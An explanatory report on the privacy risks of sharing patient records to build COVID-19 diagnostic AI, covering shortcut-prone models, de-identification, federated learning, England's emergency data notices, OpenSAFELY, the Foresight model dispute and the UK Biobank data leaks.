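# Privacy risks of sharing patient data for AI-based pandemic diagnosis, and federated learning as a response

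## Why pandemic diagnosis needed many hospitals' data, and how records can be exposed

AI-based pandemic diagnosis is the use of machine learning to detect an infectious disease, or to predict how it will develop in a patient, from data such as chest scans, blood tests and readings from wearable devices. Researchers attempted it on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. Machine learning models learn from examples, here the records of people with and without the disease, and a single hospital seldom had enough of them. Hospitals, governments and technology companies therefore gathered records from many places, often by pooling, which means copying records from several sources into one place for analysis or training. Thieves can steal these copies, strangers can trace them back to patients, and later owners can put them to new uses. Federated learning responds to this problem by training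 one model across many hospitals while each hospital keeps its own records.

### The diagnostic task in 2020

The standard test for COVID-19, RT-PCR, detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe hopes that software that reads chest X-rays could guide treatment where hospitals lacked enough swab tests, and settle cases in which doctors suspected that the swab had missed an infection. Other teams worked with CT scans, which show the lungs in thin slices and more detail, or with blood counts, temperature and heart rate. Researchers also used smartwatches to look for the illness in people who had not yet seen a doctor.

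A second group of models tried to predict which patients already known to be ill would die, need a breathing tube, or need oxygen. According to *Tracking and predicting COVID-19 radiological trajectory on chest X-rays using deep learning*, some of these models predicted the need for a ventilator from X-rays about three days ahead, with over 90% accuracy. Figures like that were common in 2020 and deserved suspicion, but explaining why requires a few definitions.

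A machine-learning model is in effect a very long formula, and its weights are the numbers in that formula, often millions of them. Training sets these weights. The computer runs an X-ray through the formula, compares the answer with the correct label ("COVID-19" or "not COVID-19"), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of X-rays. After training, the model can run without the records, but its weights are still a product of them, which matters for privacy.

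Sensitivity and specificity measure how well the finished model separates ill people from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic and 20 of them have COVID-19. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would find 18 of the 20 but wrongly flag 98 of the other 980, which is more than five false alarms for every case it finds.

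Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not show this. A program that told everybody in that clinic they were healthy would be 98% accurate. In *Experiments of Federated Learning for COVID-19 Chest X-ray Images* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2020), four networks correctly classified between 87% and 91% of all test images, but only between 50% and 74% of those that showed COVID-19.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the alarm threshold the user sets. A lower threshold catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. The AUC (called AUROC or C index in some papers) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a model can have an excellent AUC and still estimate every patient's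 risk at twice its true value. Statisticians call the match between predicted and actual risk calibration, and check it separately.

### Too few patients, and too much alike

Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University, and an international team kept a running count of these models from spring 2020. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reports 66 models found by 7 April, 47 of them for diagnosis. Some of the samples were very small. One Chinese team built a blood-test model from 108 patients, 12 of whom had the disease, and reported an AUC of 0.99. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* describes a CT score that reached an AUC of 0.90 for predicting death in a study of 27 patients.

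The team updated the review several times and the counts changed with each version, so different figures circulate. The third update covers papers up to 1 July 2020 and is the last to include diagnosis. In it, Wynants and colleagues assessed 232 models: 118 for diagnosis (75 of them reading medical images), 107 for predicting the course of the illness, and seven for estimating risk in the general population. They rated 226 at high risk of bias, six at unclear risk and none at low risk. A high risk of bias means that a model would probably perform worse in use than its published accuracy suggests, because of how its developers chose patients or handled the statistics.

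Small samples were a large part of the problem. The median model in that update was trained on data from 338 patients, 69 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict. A model with many weights and so few cases to learn from tends to fit the peculiarities of those patients, which is called overfitting. Three quarters of the models used data from a single country, and 97 of the 232 used data from China alone.

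The final version of the review by Wynants and colleagues, published in 2022, dropped diagnostic models because swab tests had become widely available. Of 606 models and re-tests of models for predicting risk or the course of illness, the reviewers rated 545 at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Only seven of the 29 were new models, and four of those seven belong to one British family, Qcovid, which estimates the risk of hospital admission and death for the general population. Sample size partly explains why this family did better. General-population models were based on a median of more than 1.6 million people, compared with 397 for models of patients already ill, and a smaller but still high share of them were rated at high risk of bias (69%, compared with 90%).

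A separate review by Michael Roberts and colleagues at Cambridge looked only at models that read chest X-rays or CT scans. The University of Cambridge reported that their search found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020. An initial screening left 415, a quality check left 62, and none of the 62 was of potential clinical use. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) gives 415 as the number of tools the team looked at, but that is the count after the initial screening, and the team reviewed only 62 in full.

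The second failing is sameness, which does not show up in a patient count. A hospital's scans come from its own machines, staff and local population, and a model trained only on those scans cannot separate their effects from signs of the disease. James Rudd, one of the Cambridge reviewers, warned that a model from one hospital might not work in the next town. The reviewers also noted that several teams had used children's scans as examples of people without COVID-19 and adults' scans as examples of people with it, so their models learned to distinguish children from adults. The Cambridge group trained a model on a mixture of scans from patients lying down and standing up. Seriously ill patients were more likely to be lying down, so the model learned to predict severe disease from posture. MIT Technology Review reported that other models picked up the typeface that certain hospitals used on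 their scans.

DeGrave and colleagues measured how much such shortcuts hurt performance. They built a network the way many published detectors were built. The COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, mostly cropped from scientific papers, and the comparison images came from an archive of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. The network did well on new images from the same two sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

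To find out why, they traced which parts of each image had driven the answer. The network often relied on the position of the patient's shoulders and on the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the two collections. When the team pasted in letters of the style more common in COVID-19 images, the network predicted higher odds of COVID-19. They then trained the network on the Spanish images alone, with ill and healthy patients from the same region, and it again did badly on outside images.

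Dou, So and colleagues (2021), in *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT*, examined what a model gains when other hospitals join its training. They trained one model at each of three Hong Kong hospitals, which had 7, 65 and 3 patients, and one federated model across all three. They then tested how well each model found lung damage in new scans. On scans from 35 German patients, at a setting that allowed one false alarm per ten slices, the single-hospital models found between 63% and 67% of the damaged areas and the federated model found 73%. On scans from ten patients in Shenzhen, the single-hospital models found between 53% and 79% and the federated model found 85%. On new scans from the three Hong Kong hospitals, however, the model from the 65-patient hospital did about as well as the federated one, with an AUC of 0.954 against 0.953. The study is a proof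 of concept with very few patients, but it suggests that the benefit of extra hospitals lies in scans from places that weren't in the training data.

Data from more hospitals would not have fixed every model. In their final update, Wynants and colleagues judged that a quarter of the 606 models had sound data and went wrong only in the statistics. Merging collections can also cause problems. Derek Driggs of the Cambridge group uses the term "Frankenstein data sets" for public collections assembled from several others. These can contain the same scan more than once, so a team may test its model on images it was trained on. COVID-19 diagnosis needed records from many hospitals, with each hospital supplying data on both ill and healthy patients so that a typeface or marker was not associated with the disease. It also needed documentation of where each record came from.

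Liu and colleagues write that hospitals did not release their images because of patient privacy, and that this led to a shortage of training data. Many teams fell back on the public collections despite their faults. In 2020, Wynants and colleagues called for the immediate sharing of well-documented records of individual patients, and DeGrave and colleagues asked researchers to routinely report details of the patients, the hospital and how each image was processed. Those details make it easier to spot when a model relies on a shortcut, but several of them also make it easier to identify a patient.

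### How identifiable a record is

Whether a record can be traced to a person is a matter of degree. The table shows one invented patient at each stage.

| Type of data | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | The record carries a name or another direct identifier | Maria Duarte, born 4 May 1951, admitted to St Anne's Hospital on 3 April 2020, blood oxygen 88% |
| Pseudonymised | A code replaces the identity, and whoever holds the key can reverse it | Patient 40771, born 1951, admitted to St Anne's Hospital on 3 April 2020, blood oxygen 88% |
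| De-identified | Names and other direct identifiers are gone, but the record may still be traceable | Woman, 68, admitted in 2020, blood oxygen 88% |
| Anonymous | Nobody could reasonably trace the information to a person | Of 212 women aged 65 to 74 admitted in the region, 61 needed a ventilator |

People often call the third kind "anonymised", which promises more than it delivers.

The best-known definition of de-identified health data comes from a US law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains two ways to meet this definition. Under Expert Determination, a qualified specialist analyses the data and documents why the risk of identification is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and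 the patient's relatives, employers and household members, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

The first three of the 18 identifiers are names, places smaller than a state, and all dates more exact than a year, such as those of birth, admission, discharge and death, together with any age over 89. Five are ways to reach a person: telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet protocol addresses. Seven are numbers that an institution assigns: social security, medical record, health plan, account, certificate or licence, vehicle, and device numbers. Two come from the body: biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints, and full-face photographs. The last is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. As an exception to the rule on places, the first three digits of a postcode may stay if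 more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, according to *Patient identifiers from HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2018), Oregon Health & Science University's reprint of the regulation.

De-identified records can still include diagnoses, blood results, sex, year of admission, state and the chest X-ray itself. They can also include a code that lets the hospital find the patient again, as long as the hospital keeps the key to itself, so a file can be both de-identified in the American sense and pseudonymised. The legal news service JD Supra reports that the official guidance accepts some remaining risk of identification under both de-identification routes, even when a hospital applies them properly. Rahimian, Panny and Joshi (2026) are more critical in *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare*, arguing that conventional anonymisation suits exchanges between parties who already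 trust one another, because attackers have repeatedly defeated it by linking records to other sources.

### Five risks and three protections

Patients whose records help to train a model can come to harm in five ways.

1. Theft or careless release: an intruder copies a hospital's database, or a researcher uploads a file of patients to a public website by mistake.
2. Re-identification, which means working out whose record a de-identified record is: a colleague who knows a woman's age, her state and the rare disease she has finds the only record that fits.
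3. Reuse beyond the original purpose: an agency collects test results to follow the epidemic and later lets a company build a commercial product from them.
4. Inference of facts a person never disclosed: a chest X-ray gives away the patient's sex even after someone has deleted that column from the file, since DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could read sex from X-rays accurately, including X-rays from new hospitals.
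5. Leakage from the trained model: an outsider feeds a man's scan to a published model and judges from its unusually confident answer that the scan was in the training data, and so that he was a patient in the study.

The harm depends on who learns the fact. Rahimian and colleagues describe a patient who is considering joining a clinical trial and has a heart condition that raises the risk of a stroke by two percentage points. A stroke costs $30,000, so an insurer that found out would add $600 to the premium, and the patient may reasonably decide not to join.

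Each of the main technical and organisational protections covers some of the five risks. Federated learning sends a shared model to every hospital, institution or device taking part (each called a site), which trains it on its own data. A coordinating server then combines the resulting changes, usually by averaging them. This targets theft or careless release, and reuse beyond the original purpose, because nobody assembles a central copy of the records. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation, such as the training of a model, so that the result would be nearly the same with or without any one person's record. It targets leakage from the trained model and, more generally, inferences about an individual from published results. In the insurance example, a fairly strict setting lowers the largest possible premium increase from $600 to about $5. Controlled access keeps the records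 inside a secure research environment, a computer system where approved researchers can analyse them but not remove them. It targets re-identification, careless release and reuse, since the operator decides who works with the records and for what purpose, but the operator still holds a full copy that an intruder could steal.

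## England's pandemic records and the Foresight model

England began the pandemic with unusually rich patient data. The National Health Service (NHS) treats nearly the whole population, and nearly everyone has a general practitioner (GP), a family doctor whose practice keeps a record of their diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. But doctors have a legal duty of confidentiality to their patients, so a hospital or practice normally needs consent or a specific legal permission to share identifiable records for anything other than the patient's own care. In March 2020 the government set that duty aside for work on COVID-19. Five years later, doctors' organisations learned that researchers had used data supplied for pandemic research to train a general medical prediction model, and asked who had allowed it.

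### The emergency notices

The legal instrument was the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002, or COPI. They permit health bodies to diagnose, track and control infectious diseases using confidential patient information, meaning information that identifies a patient and reveals something about their condition or treatment. Regulation 3(4) also lets the health secretary order health bodies to use the information for these purposes.

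The health secretary, Matt Hancock, issued such an order on 20 March 2020 to NHS England, the body that runs the health service. Its text, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Covid-19* (2020), required NHS England to use the records only for COVID-19 purposes, at the request of the department or another authorised body, and to log what it did with them. The order would lapse on 30 September 2020 unless Hancock renewed it. Similar orders went to NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, and to hospitals, GP practices and local councils.

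The government repeatedly renewed the orders, which were written to last six months. They expired after 27 months, on 30 June 2022, according to NHS Digital's *Control of patient information (COPI) notice*. NHS England's *COPI Notice Exit Guidance* (2022) told organisations to stop using the records unless they found another legal basis, and pointed most researchers to a separate regulation for which they would have to apply. It also advised organisations to consider keeping, rather than deleting, records that the public inquiry into the pandemic might want to see. NHS England continued to receive confidential records after the orders expired. Other organisations no longer had to send them, but the regulations still allowed them to.

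### The Data Store and its contractors

NHS England's first large collection under these powers was the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, which brought data together to show ministers and managers where cases were rising, how many beds were free and which hospitals had ventilators. NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment NHS COVID-19 Data Store* (2022) lists 35 types of data, which it describes as an incomplete list. They include hospital admissions, calls to the 111 medical helpline, COVID-19 test results, GP data, information on people isolating at home, and stocks of oxygen. Some records arrived with identities attached. A small NHS team checked these in a restricted area and replaced the identities with codes before analysts could see them.

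NHS England's public page about the project, *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*, states that the data "does not identify any individual". That is too strong for pseudonymised records, which can still be traced to individuals. The risk assessment acknowledges that analysts could re-identify someone by accident. It rates this as unlikely but mentions plans to log such cases.

The assessment gives 15 March 2020 as the project's start date, five days before the order. NHS England wrote that it would not seek patients' views because the work had to happen very quickly. Its Caldicott Guardian, the senior official responsible for patient confidentiality, signed the assessment on 11 May and noted that the review was retrospective.

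The store ran on Microsoft's cloud. Palantir, an American data-analysis company best known for its work for US intelligence agencies, supplied Foundry, the software that joined the datasets and displayed them on dashboards. Staff from the London AI company Faculty and the consultancies McKinsey and Deloitte analysed the results. NHS England said none of them had access to records with names.

The public learned the terms of these deals only under legal pressure. *BREAKTHROUGH*, by the legal campaign group Foxglove, gives the timeline. Foxglove filed a freedom of information request on 3 April 2020, six days after the government announced the project. In mid-May the government was still weighing the public interest against the companies' commercial interests. It released the contracts on 5 June, hours before the news site openDemocracy was due to start court proceedings.

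openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech* reported that Faculty was to receive more than £1 million and Palantir, reportedly, £1. The original terms also gave companies, including those two, intellectual property rights in what they created, and let them train their own models on the data and profit from them. Government lawyers replied that an amendment to Faculty's contract had fixed this, but did not release the amendment. For AI this clause mattered more than the price. A company that has to hand back every record at the end of a contract can still keep a model trained on them.

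Palantir first charged a nominal fee, but in December 2020 it won a £23m follow-on contract, reported in Digital Health News' *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020). The NHS had promised to have the data "destroyed or returned" after the emergency. Palantir's agreement required the company to delete its data or give it back to NHS England, which left NHS England free to keep it. openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2023) reported that by April 2023, ten months after the notices lapsed, Palantir was processing NHS data for 300 purposes.

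### Chest scans from many hospitals

The Data Store was for managers, and the important collection for diagnostic AI was the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. NHSX, the NHS's digital unit, set up the database with the British Society of Thoracic Imaging, Royal Surrey hospital trust and the AI company Faculty.

*An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* (Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) describes how the database worked. Hospitals sent chest X-rays and CT scans of patients who had taken a COVID-19 swab test within three weeks of the scan. For patients who tested positive, they also sent older images, back to January 2017, and a spreadsheet of medical history, measurements on admission, treatment and outcome. For those who tested negative, they sent little more than the images and the test result, to reduce the work for ward staff. Software at Royal Surrey removed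 the identifiers from each image before saving it. A one-way formula gave a patient's images and spreadsheet the same code so that staff could match them. The database also kept each patient's NHS number in encrypted form for linking to other national datasets.

This design addressed several of the faults in the public collections. The comparison group consisted of patients whom doctors had suspected of having COVID-19, so a model could not succeed by telling adults from children. Many hospitals supplied both groups, and the files recorded which machine took each image. The NHS also held back some patients' data as a hidden test set so that it could test companies' products before buying them. By the time of *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the database held 45,635 X-rays of 19,700 patients from 26 hospital centres. Its researchers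 removed every patient from the Leeds area before training so that they could test the models on a hospital group absent from the training data.

The collection was large but not representative. In a snapshot from October 2020, Cushnan and colleagues found that most patients with positive tests came from the Midlands, many of them through one urban hospital, and very few came from Wales or the north of England. White patients made up 72% of those with positive tests, compared with 83% in a large study of COVID-19 admissions. Most of the clinical fields were less than half complete, as busy hospitals had sent what they could.

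A committee decided who could use the database. It granted access only for COVID-19 research, for one year at a time with the option to renew, according to NHS England's *How patient data is used in the NCCID*. Technology companies could apply as well as universities. Successful applicants received credentials for the cloud storage that held the files. This is less restrictive than a secure research environment, because users with such credentials can normally copy files out. The proposal for a wider national imaging platform that grew out of the database did include a secure environment, according to *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development*. UCADI, a federated study, also used the scans.

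### OpenSAFELY: sending the code to the records

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, working on behalf of NHS England, built a system that needed no large transfer of GP records. *OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020) describes the system and its first study. The system relies on a few software companies that already store the records of most English GP practices. One of them, TPP, held the records of 24 million patients, about 40% of the population. An analysis has five steps.

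1. Inside TPP's own data centre, the system creates a pseudonymised version of the GP records, some 20 billion rows of diagnoses, prescriptions and measurements.
2. Other bodies send in smaller datasets, such as death registrations, under matching codes, and the system links them to the GP records.
3. Researchers write their code outside the data centre. They practise on synthetic records, which describe invented patients, and post the code on a public website.
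4. The system fetches the code, builds a table with one row per patient and runs the analysis on it.
5. Staff check the results by hand and release only figures about groups.

The system also publishes a log of every run, so anyone can look up which project used the records and what its code did. In the first study, only two authors could run code on the real data, and no individual's record left TPP's servers.

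That study followed 17,278,392 adults from 1 February to 6 May 2020, during which 10,926 died with COVID-19. It reported hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups while holding other recorded factors equal. Men died at 1.59 times the rate of women, and people aged 80 or over at more than 20 times the rate of people in their fifties. The rate in the most deprived fifth of the population was 1.79 times that in the least deprived. Black and South Asian people died at 1.48 and 1.45 times the rate of white people, and existing illness and deprivation explained only a small part of the gap. *Risk factors for excess all-cause mortality during the first wave*, a separate study of GP records, later found broadly similar results on ethnicity.

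Even with 17 million records, the study produced misleading results, which the researchers acknowledged. When they adjusted for every factor, current smokers appeared to die less often than people who had never smoked, with a hazard ratio of 0.89. The cause was the adjustment for chronic lung disease, which removed part of the harm they were trying to measure, because smoking causes the disease. When they adjusted only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, the ratio rose to 1.07, too close to 1 to show a difference either way. The data were also incomplete. TPP served only 17% of London practices, although many of the early cases were in London, and 26% of records lacked the patient's ethnicity.

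OpenSAFELY protects best against careless release and hidden reuse. Researchers never hold a file that they could lose or upload by mistake, and a project with an unexpected purpose would appear in the public log. The system protects less against theft, since an intruder who broke into TPP would find all the data there, though that was true before OpenSAFELY existed. It is also inconvenient, because researchers cannot browse the data and someone has to inspect each result. Inspection works well for a table of hazard ratios but would be much harder for a neural network, because nobody can tell by reading millions of weights whether they contain traces of a patient.

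The government came to treat OpenSAFELY as the proper route for GP data on COVID-19. In autumn 2022 it issued a narrower notice to GPs, and *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notification to organisations to share information* (2022) specified that using the platform would count as compliance. In 2025 NHS England approved extending OpenSAFELY to research on other conditions and wrote to GP practices about the change.

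### What the emergency powers made possible

The case for the emergency powers is strong. In spring 2020 the government had to decide whom to advise to stay at home, which depended on who was dying of COVID-19. Fewer than one in 10,000 adults under 40 died of it in the 90 days that Williamson and colleagues examined. Separating the effect of a condition such as diabetes from those of age, weight and poverty takes thousands of deaths, and therefore millions of records. Other evidence was limited. A Chinese report on 44,672 patients could not adjust for age, and a French study of obesity among intensive-care patients included only 124 people.

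Asking for consent would not have filled the gap. Nobody can enrol 17 million people in a few weeks, and patients who had already died could not consent. People who volunteer for research tend to be healthier and better off than those who don't, so a study of volunteers would have been weakest on poverty and ethnicity, where the findings mattered most. Seeking consent would also have delayed the results. The OpenSAFELY study was published on 8 July 2020, two months after the last death it counted, and showed that most of the conditions on the government's list of vulnerable people did raise the risk of death. *Risks of covid-19 hospital admission and death for people with learning disability*, a later study on the same platform, covered a group that smaller studies could easily have missed.

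An order also makes institutions more willing to share data. A hospital's lawyer who is unsure whether sharing is legal will usually refuse, because the hospital is blamed for a breach but gets little credit for a discovery made elsewhere. NHS England said in its exit guidance that the notices had given health professionals "the security and confidence to share data".

These arguments justify changing the law quickly, but they don't show that every project needed a new central copy of the data. OpenSAFELY worked under the same emergency powers and left the GP records with the company that already held them. The argument for copying was stronger for scans, because the images were stored in dozens of separate hospital archives. Sending code to those archives would have meant installing and maintaining software at every hospital during the pandemic.

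### Foresight and the question of purpose

In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training a model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people, effectively everyone in England, as part of a national pilot. The first version, described in *Foresight* (2022), was trained on records from two London hospital trusts and an American intensive-care dataset.

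Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a hospital admission, much as a chatbot's language model learns to predict the next word in a sentence. According to Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, it is built on Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to use. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the training data contained over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023, or about 175 events per person. The developers argue that only data on this scale can teach a model about rare diseases and minority groups, which small datasets leave out.

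The technical protections were considerable. NHS England removed direct identifiers and kept the records in its Secure Data Environment, the kind of research environment that the European Union's new health data law also requires. Only approved researchers could enter, and nothing could leave without a check. The trained model also had to stay inside, so outsiders could not query it to find out whose records it was trained on. NHS England states that Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but never had access to the data or the model. Someone working inside might still have been able to re-identify patients, because a sequence of 175 events can be unique to one person even without a name. Ball reports that experts have warned about this.

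However, the objection that stopped the project was about permission. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the British Medical Association (the doctors' trade union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that GP data collected for COVID-19 research was training an AI model. As data controllers, GPs are legally responsible for how others use their patients' records. The two bodies asked NHS England, through a joint committee, to halt the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed in June 2025 to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

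NHS England has defended the work throughout, telling Pulse that strict governance and controls kept the data secure. On its Foresight page, it says that the researchers went through "rigorous approval processes" before getting access and that members of the public helped approve and shape the research.

The dispute is about whether Foresight counts as COVID-19 research. NHS England's description presents it as a way to predict health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic" and lists uses beyond COVID-19 among its future aims, which implies that the pilot itself stayed within COVID-19 research. Yet a model that learns to predict any of 40,000 kinds of event is a general tool as soon as it is trained. The description also mentions hospital admissions, vaccinations and "other medical records" but does not name GP records, which helps explain why GPs were surprised.

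The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner that July. It argued that NHS England could not produce evidence that it had met its own obligations, and that the only public trace was one line in a 2020 register of data uses, three years before the project began. Foresight's records were at least as well guarded as OpenSAFELY's, but Foresight had no public log. With one, the GP bodies would have seen what was happening in 2023, when they could still have objected before the training.

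Little has become public since. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it, as its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records. NHS England's page on the project, last edited in July 2025, describes it as "currently paused" and gives no outcome of the review. It is also unclear what patients would gain from a restart. medConfidential contends in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the project's preprint contains no evidence that the model succeeded.

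### Opt-outs and the Federated Data Platform

Patients in England can refuse to let the NHS use their records for research and planning, and the number who do so is the best available measure of distrust. The clearest case came in 2021, after NHS Digital announced in May that it would start copying pseudonymised records from GP practices across England into a permanent central collection on 1 July. More than a million people opted out in June. The government postponed the start, then dropped the date and promised not to begin until patients could have their data deleted after the upload and a secure research environment was ready. Opt-outs on this scale also make the remaining records less representative of the population if people who opt out differ in health or background from those who don't, and a model trained on them will have the same error.

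Palantir is now the main focus of distrust. Its pandemic work led to a much larger contract, worth £330 million, for the NHS Federated Data Platform. Digital Journal's *UK fears grow over AI giant Palantir's health service deal* (2026) says the platform is meant to coordinate hospitals and manage appointments. Stanciuc's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was driving patients to opt out, with roughly 60,000 more doing so in four months. That rise is far smaller than the one in 2021, and the link to Palantir is the minister's interpretation.

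"Federated" in the platform's name means that each hospital trust has its own section of the software and can connect it to others. The platform is designed to bring records together for staff to use, not to train a shared model across hospitals as federated learning does. NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification* describes one component, the National Data Integration Tenant, as a single route through which NHS England collects data from other organisations, including identifiable data, whereas federated learning keeps records in place. The National Data Guardian, the official watchdog for patient confidentiality, had asked who among the contractors could see the identifiable data, and revised its public statement in July after NHS England answered (National Data Guardian, 2026).

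The platform is still growing, and in September 2026 it began to take in patient data from five GP surgeries (Nicholson, 2026, *Palantir's NHS platform expands into GP patient data sharing*). Its benefits are disputed. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) compares NHS figures showing that a hospital tool cut delays by up to 28% with findings of no improvement. Frith told MPs in November that Palantir's contract would run until 2029 and that the search for a new supplier would begin in late 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The new supplier would take over the software, but NHS England would still decide which records go into it and for what purpose.

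## UK Biobank: how de-identified health data leaked and could be traced

UK Biobank is a charity that runs one of the world's largest medical research databases. Unlike the patients whose records went into England's pandemic collections without their being asked, its 500,000 participants all volunteered and signed a consent form. But for twelve years UK Biobank sent copies of its records to researchers, which OpenSAFELY's designers avoided doing. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had put some of those records on public websites, and in April sellers offered UK Biobank data on a Chinese online marketplace. None of the files contained names, so the two leaks are a good test of how much protection removing names gives.

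### What UK Biobank holds and who received copies

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010, when they were 40 to 69 years old. Each visited an assessment centre, answered questions about health and habits, gave blood and other samples, and agreed to let UK Biobank follow their health through their medical records. The collection now also includes brain scans, protein measurements and complete genome sequences. The consent covers health research in the public interest by universities and companies anywhere in the world.

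A report by UK Biobank's oversight committee, written after the April leak, describes how researchers obtained the data (UK Biobank, 2026). From 2012, researchers with an approved project could download the records to their own computers. Their institution first had to sign a contract that banned passing the data on and required its deletion when the project ended, usually after three years. More than 4,000 projects had received data this way by mid-2024, when UK Biobank stopped most downloads and moved the work to its Research Analysis Platform. It had opened this cloud system in 2021 for genome data, because the files were too large to send out.

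About 3,000 projects kept the copies they had already received until their contracts ran out, and some 1,200 of those projects were still running in April 2026. Around 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had never confirmed deleting the data.

Before releasing data, UK Biobank removes names, addresses, NHS numbers and exact dates of birth. It also withholds the name of the hospital that admitted a patient, doctors' unedited notes and rare occupations, and it blurs faces in brain scans. Participants' codes differ between projects, so two research groups can't join their files by matching codes. UK Biobank can often use the codes to tell from a screenshot which project a leaked table came from.

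In 2020 the emergency notices allowed UK Biobank to receive coded GP records of its volunteers in England for COVID-19 research. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government approved the use of these records for health research in general and made NHS England legally responsible for them. The campaign group medConfidential's page on the decision, *The Biobank Direction* (2025), calls this a broken promise because GPs had supplied a "pandemic only" dataset. The complaint resembles the one about Foresight, but it is weaker as far as patients are concerned, because UK Biobank's volunteers had agreed to the use of their health records for research and the people in Foresight's data had not. UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed in 2025 that researchers would not get GP records on the platform until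 UK Biobank could check every file leaving it.

### Patient records on code-sharing sites

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the computer code behind their results so that others can check it. Some researchers who worked with UK Biobank data uploaded the data along with the code, mostly to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. UK Biobank first detected a case in 2022, according to its chief executive, Rory Collins (*A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, 2026). By 2026 it had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to Rocher and Morley's editorial in the medical journal BMJ, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*.

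The Guardian made the problem widely known on 14 March 2026. According to Digital Health's summary, *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, one exposed file held millions of dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants. A takedown notice removes such a file from the website but not from the computer of anyone who already saved it.

UK Biobank replied that it had introduced compulsory data security training, a tool that researchers must run on their code before publishing it, and a daily automated search of code-sharing sites. These measures should reduce accidental leaks, but the oversight committee concluded that the lasting remedy was to get the downloaded copies deleted, so that researchers could not upload them by mistake.

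### The April listings

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, whom UK Biobank presumed to be in China, emailed to say someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone could download from journals' websites. Three appeared to offer individual records, and one of these advertised records, including coded diagnoses, for all 500,000 participants.

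Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told the House of Commons about the three listings on 23 April, after Alibaba had removed them with help from the British and Chinese governments. He called the incident a "legitimate download" by an accredited organisation and said "this was not … a cyber-attack", although some news outlets described it as a hack. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) reproduces the official record of his statement.

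Murray was right that nobody had broken into the system from outside, but the investigation contradicted his description of the access as "legitimate". The head of the project at the Second Xiangya Hospital told UK Biobank that a postgraduate who was not registered on it had used a colleague's login. Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of a temporary employee. The platform blocked downloads of UK Biobank's own files but let researchers export the results of their analyses, and no one checked what the results files contained. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered participants' records so that the platform treated them as results, and then exported them. The contracts forbade this.

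The third listing remains unexplained. It included a screenshot with codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained for its own inquiry belonged to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned the Xiangya and Tongji hospitals, along with Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, though it may reconsider the last two bans. Its committee warned that it had relied heavily on the institutions' accounts and had little chance to verify them.

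After the government spoke to "the vendor", Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) reported the belief that nobody had bought data from the three listings. But Xianyu only carries the advertisements. Sellers deliver the data by other means, and some of the listings mentioned a cloud storage service, so a sale completed elsewhere might leave no trace on Xianyu. A contractor working for UK Biobank did obtain at least one dataset of real participants' records from a seller.

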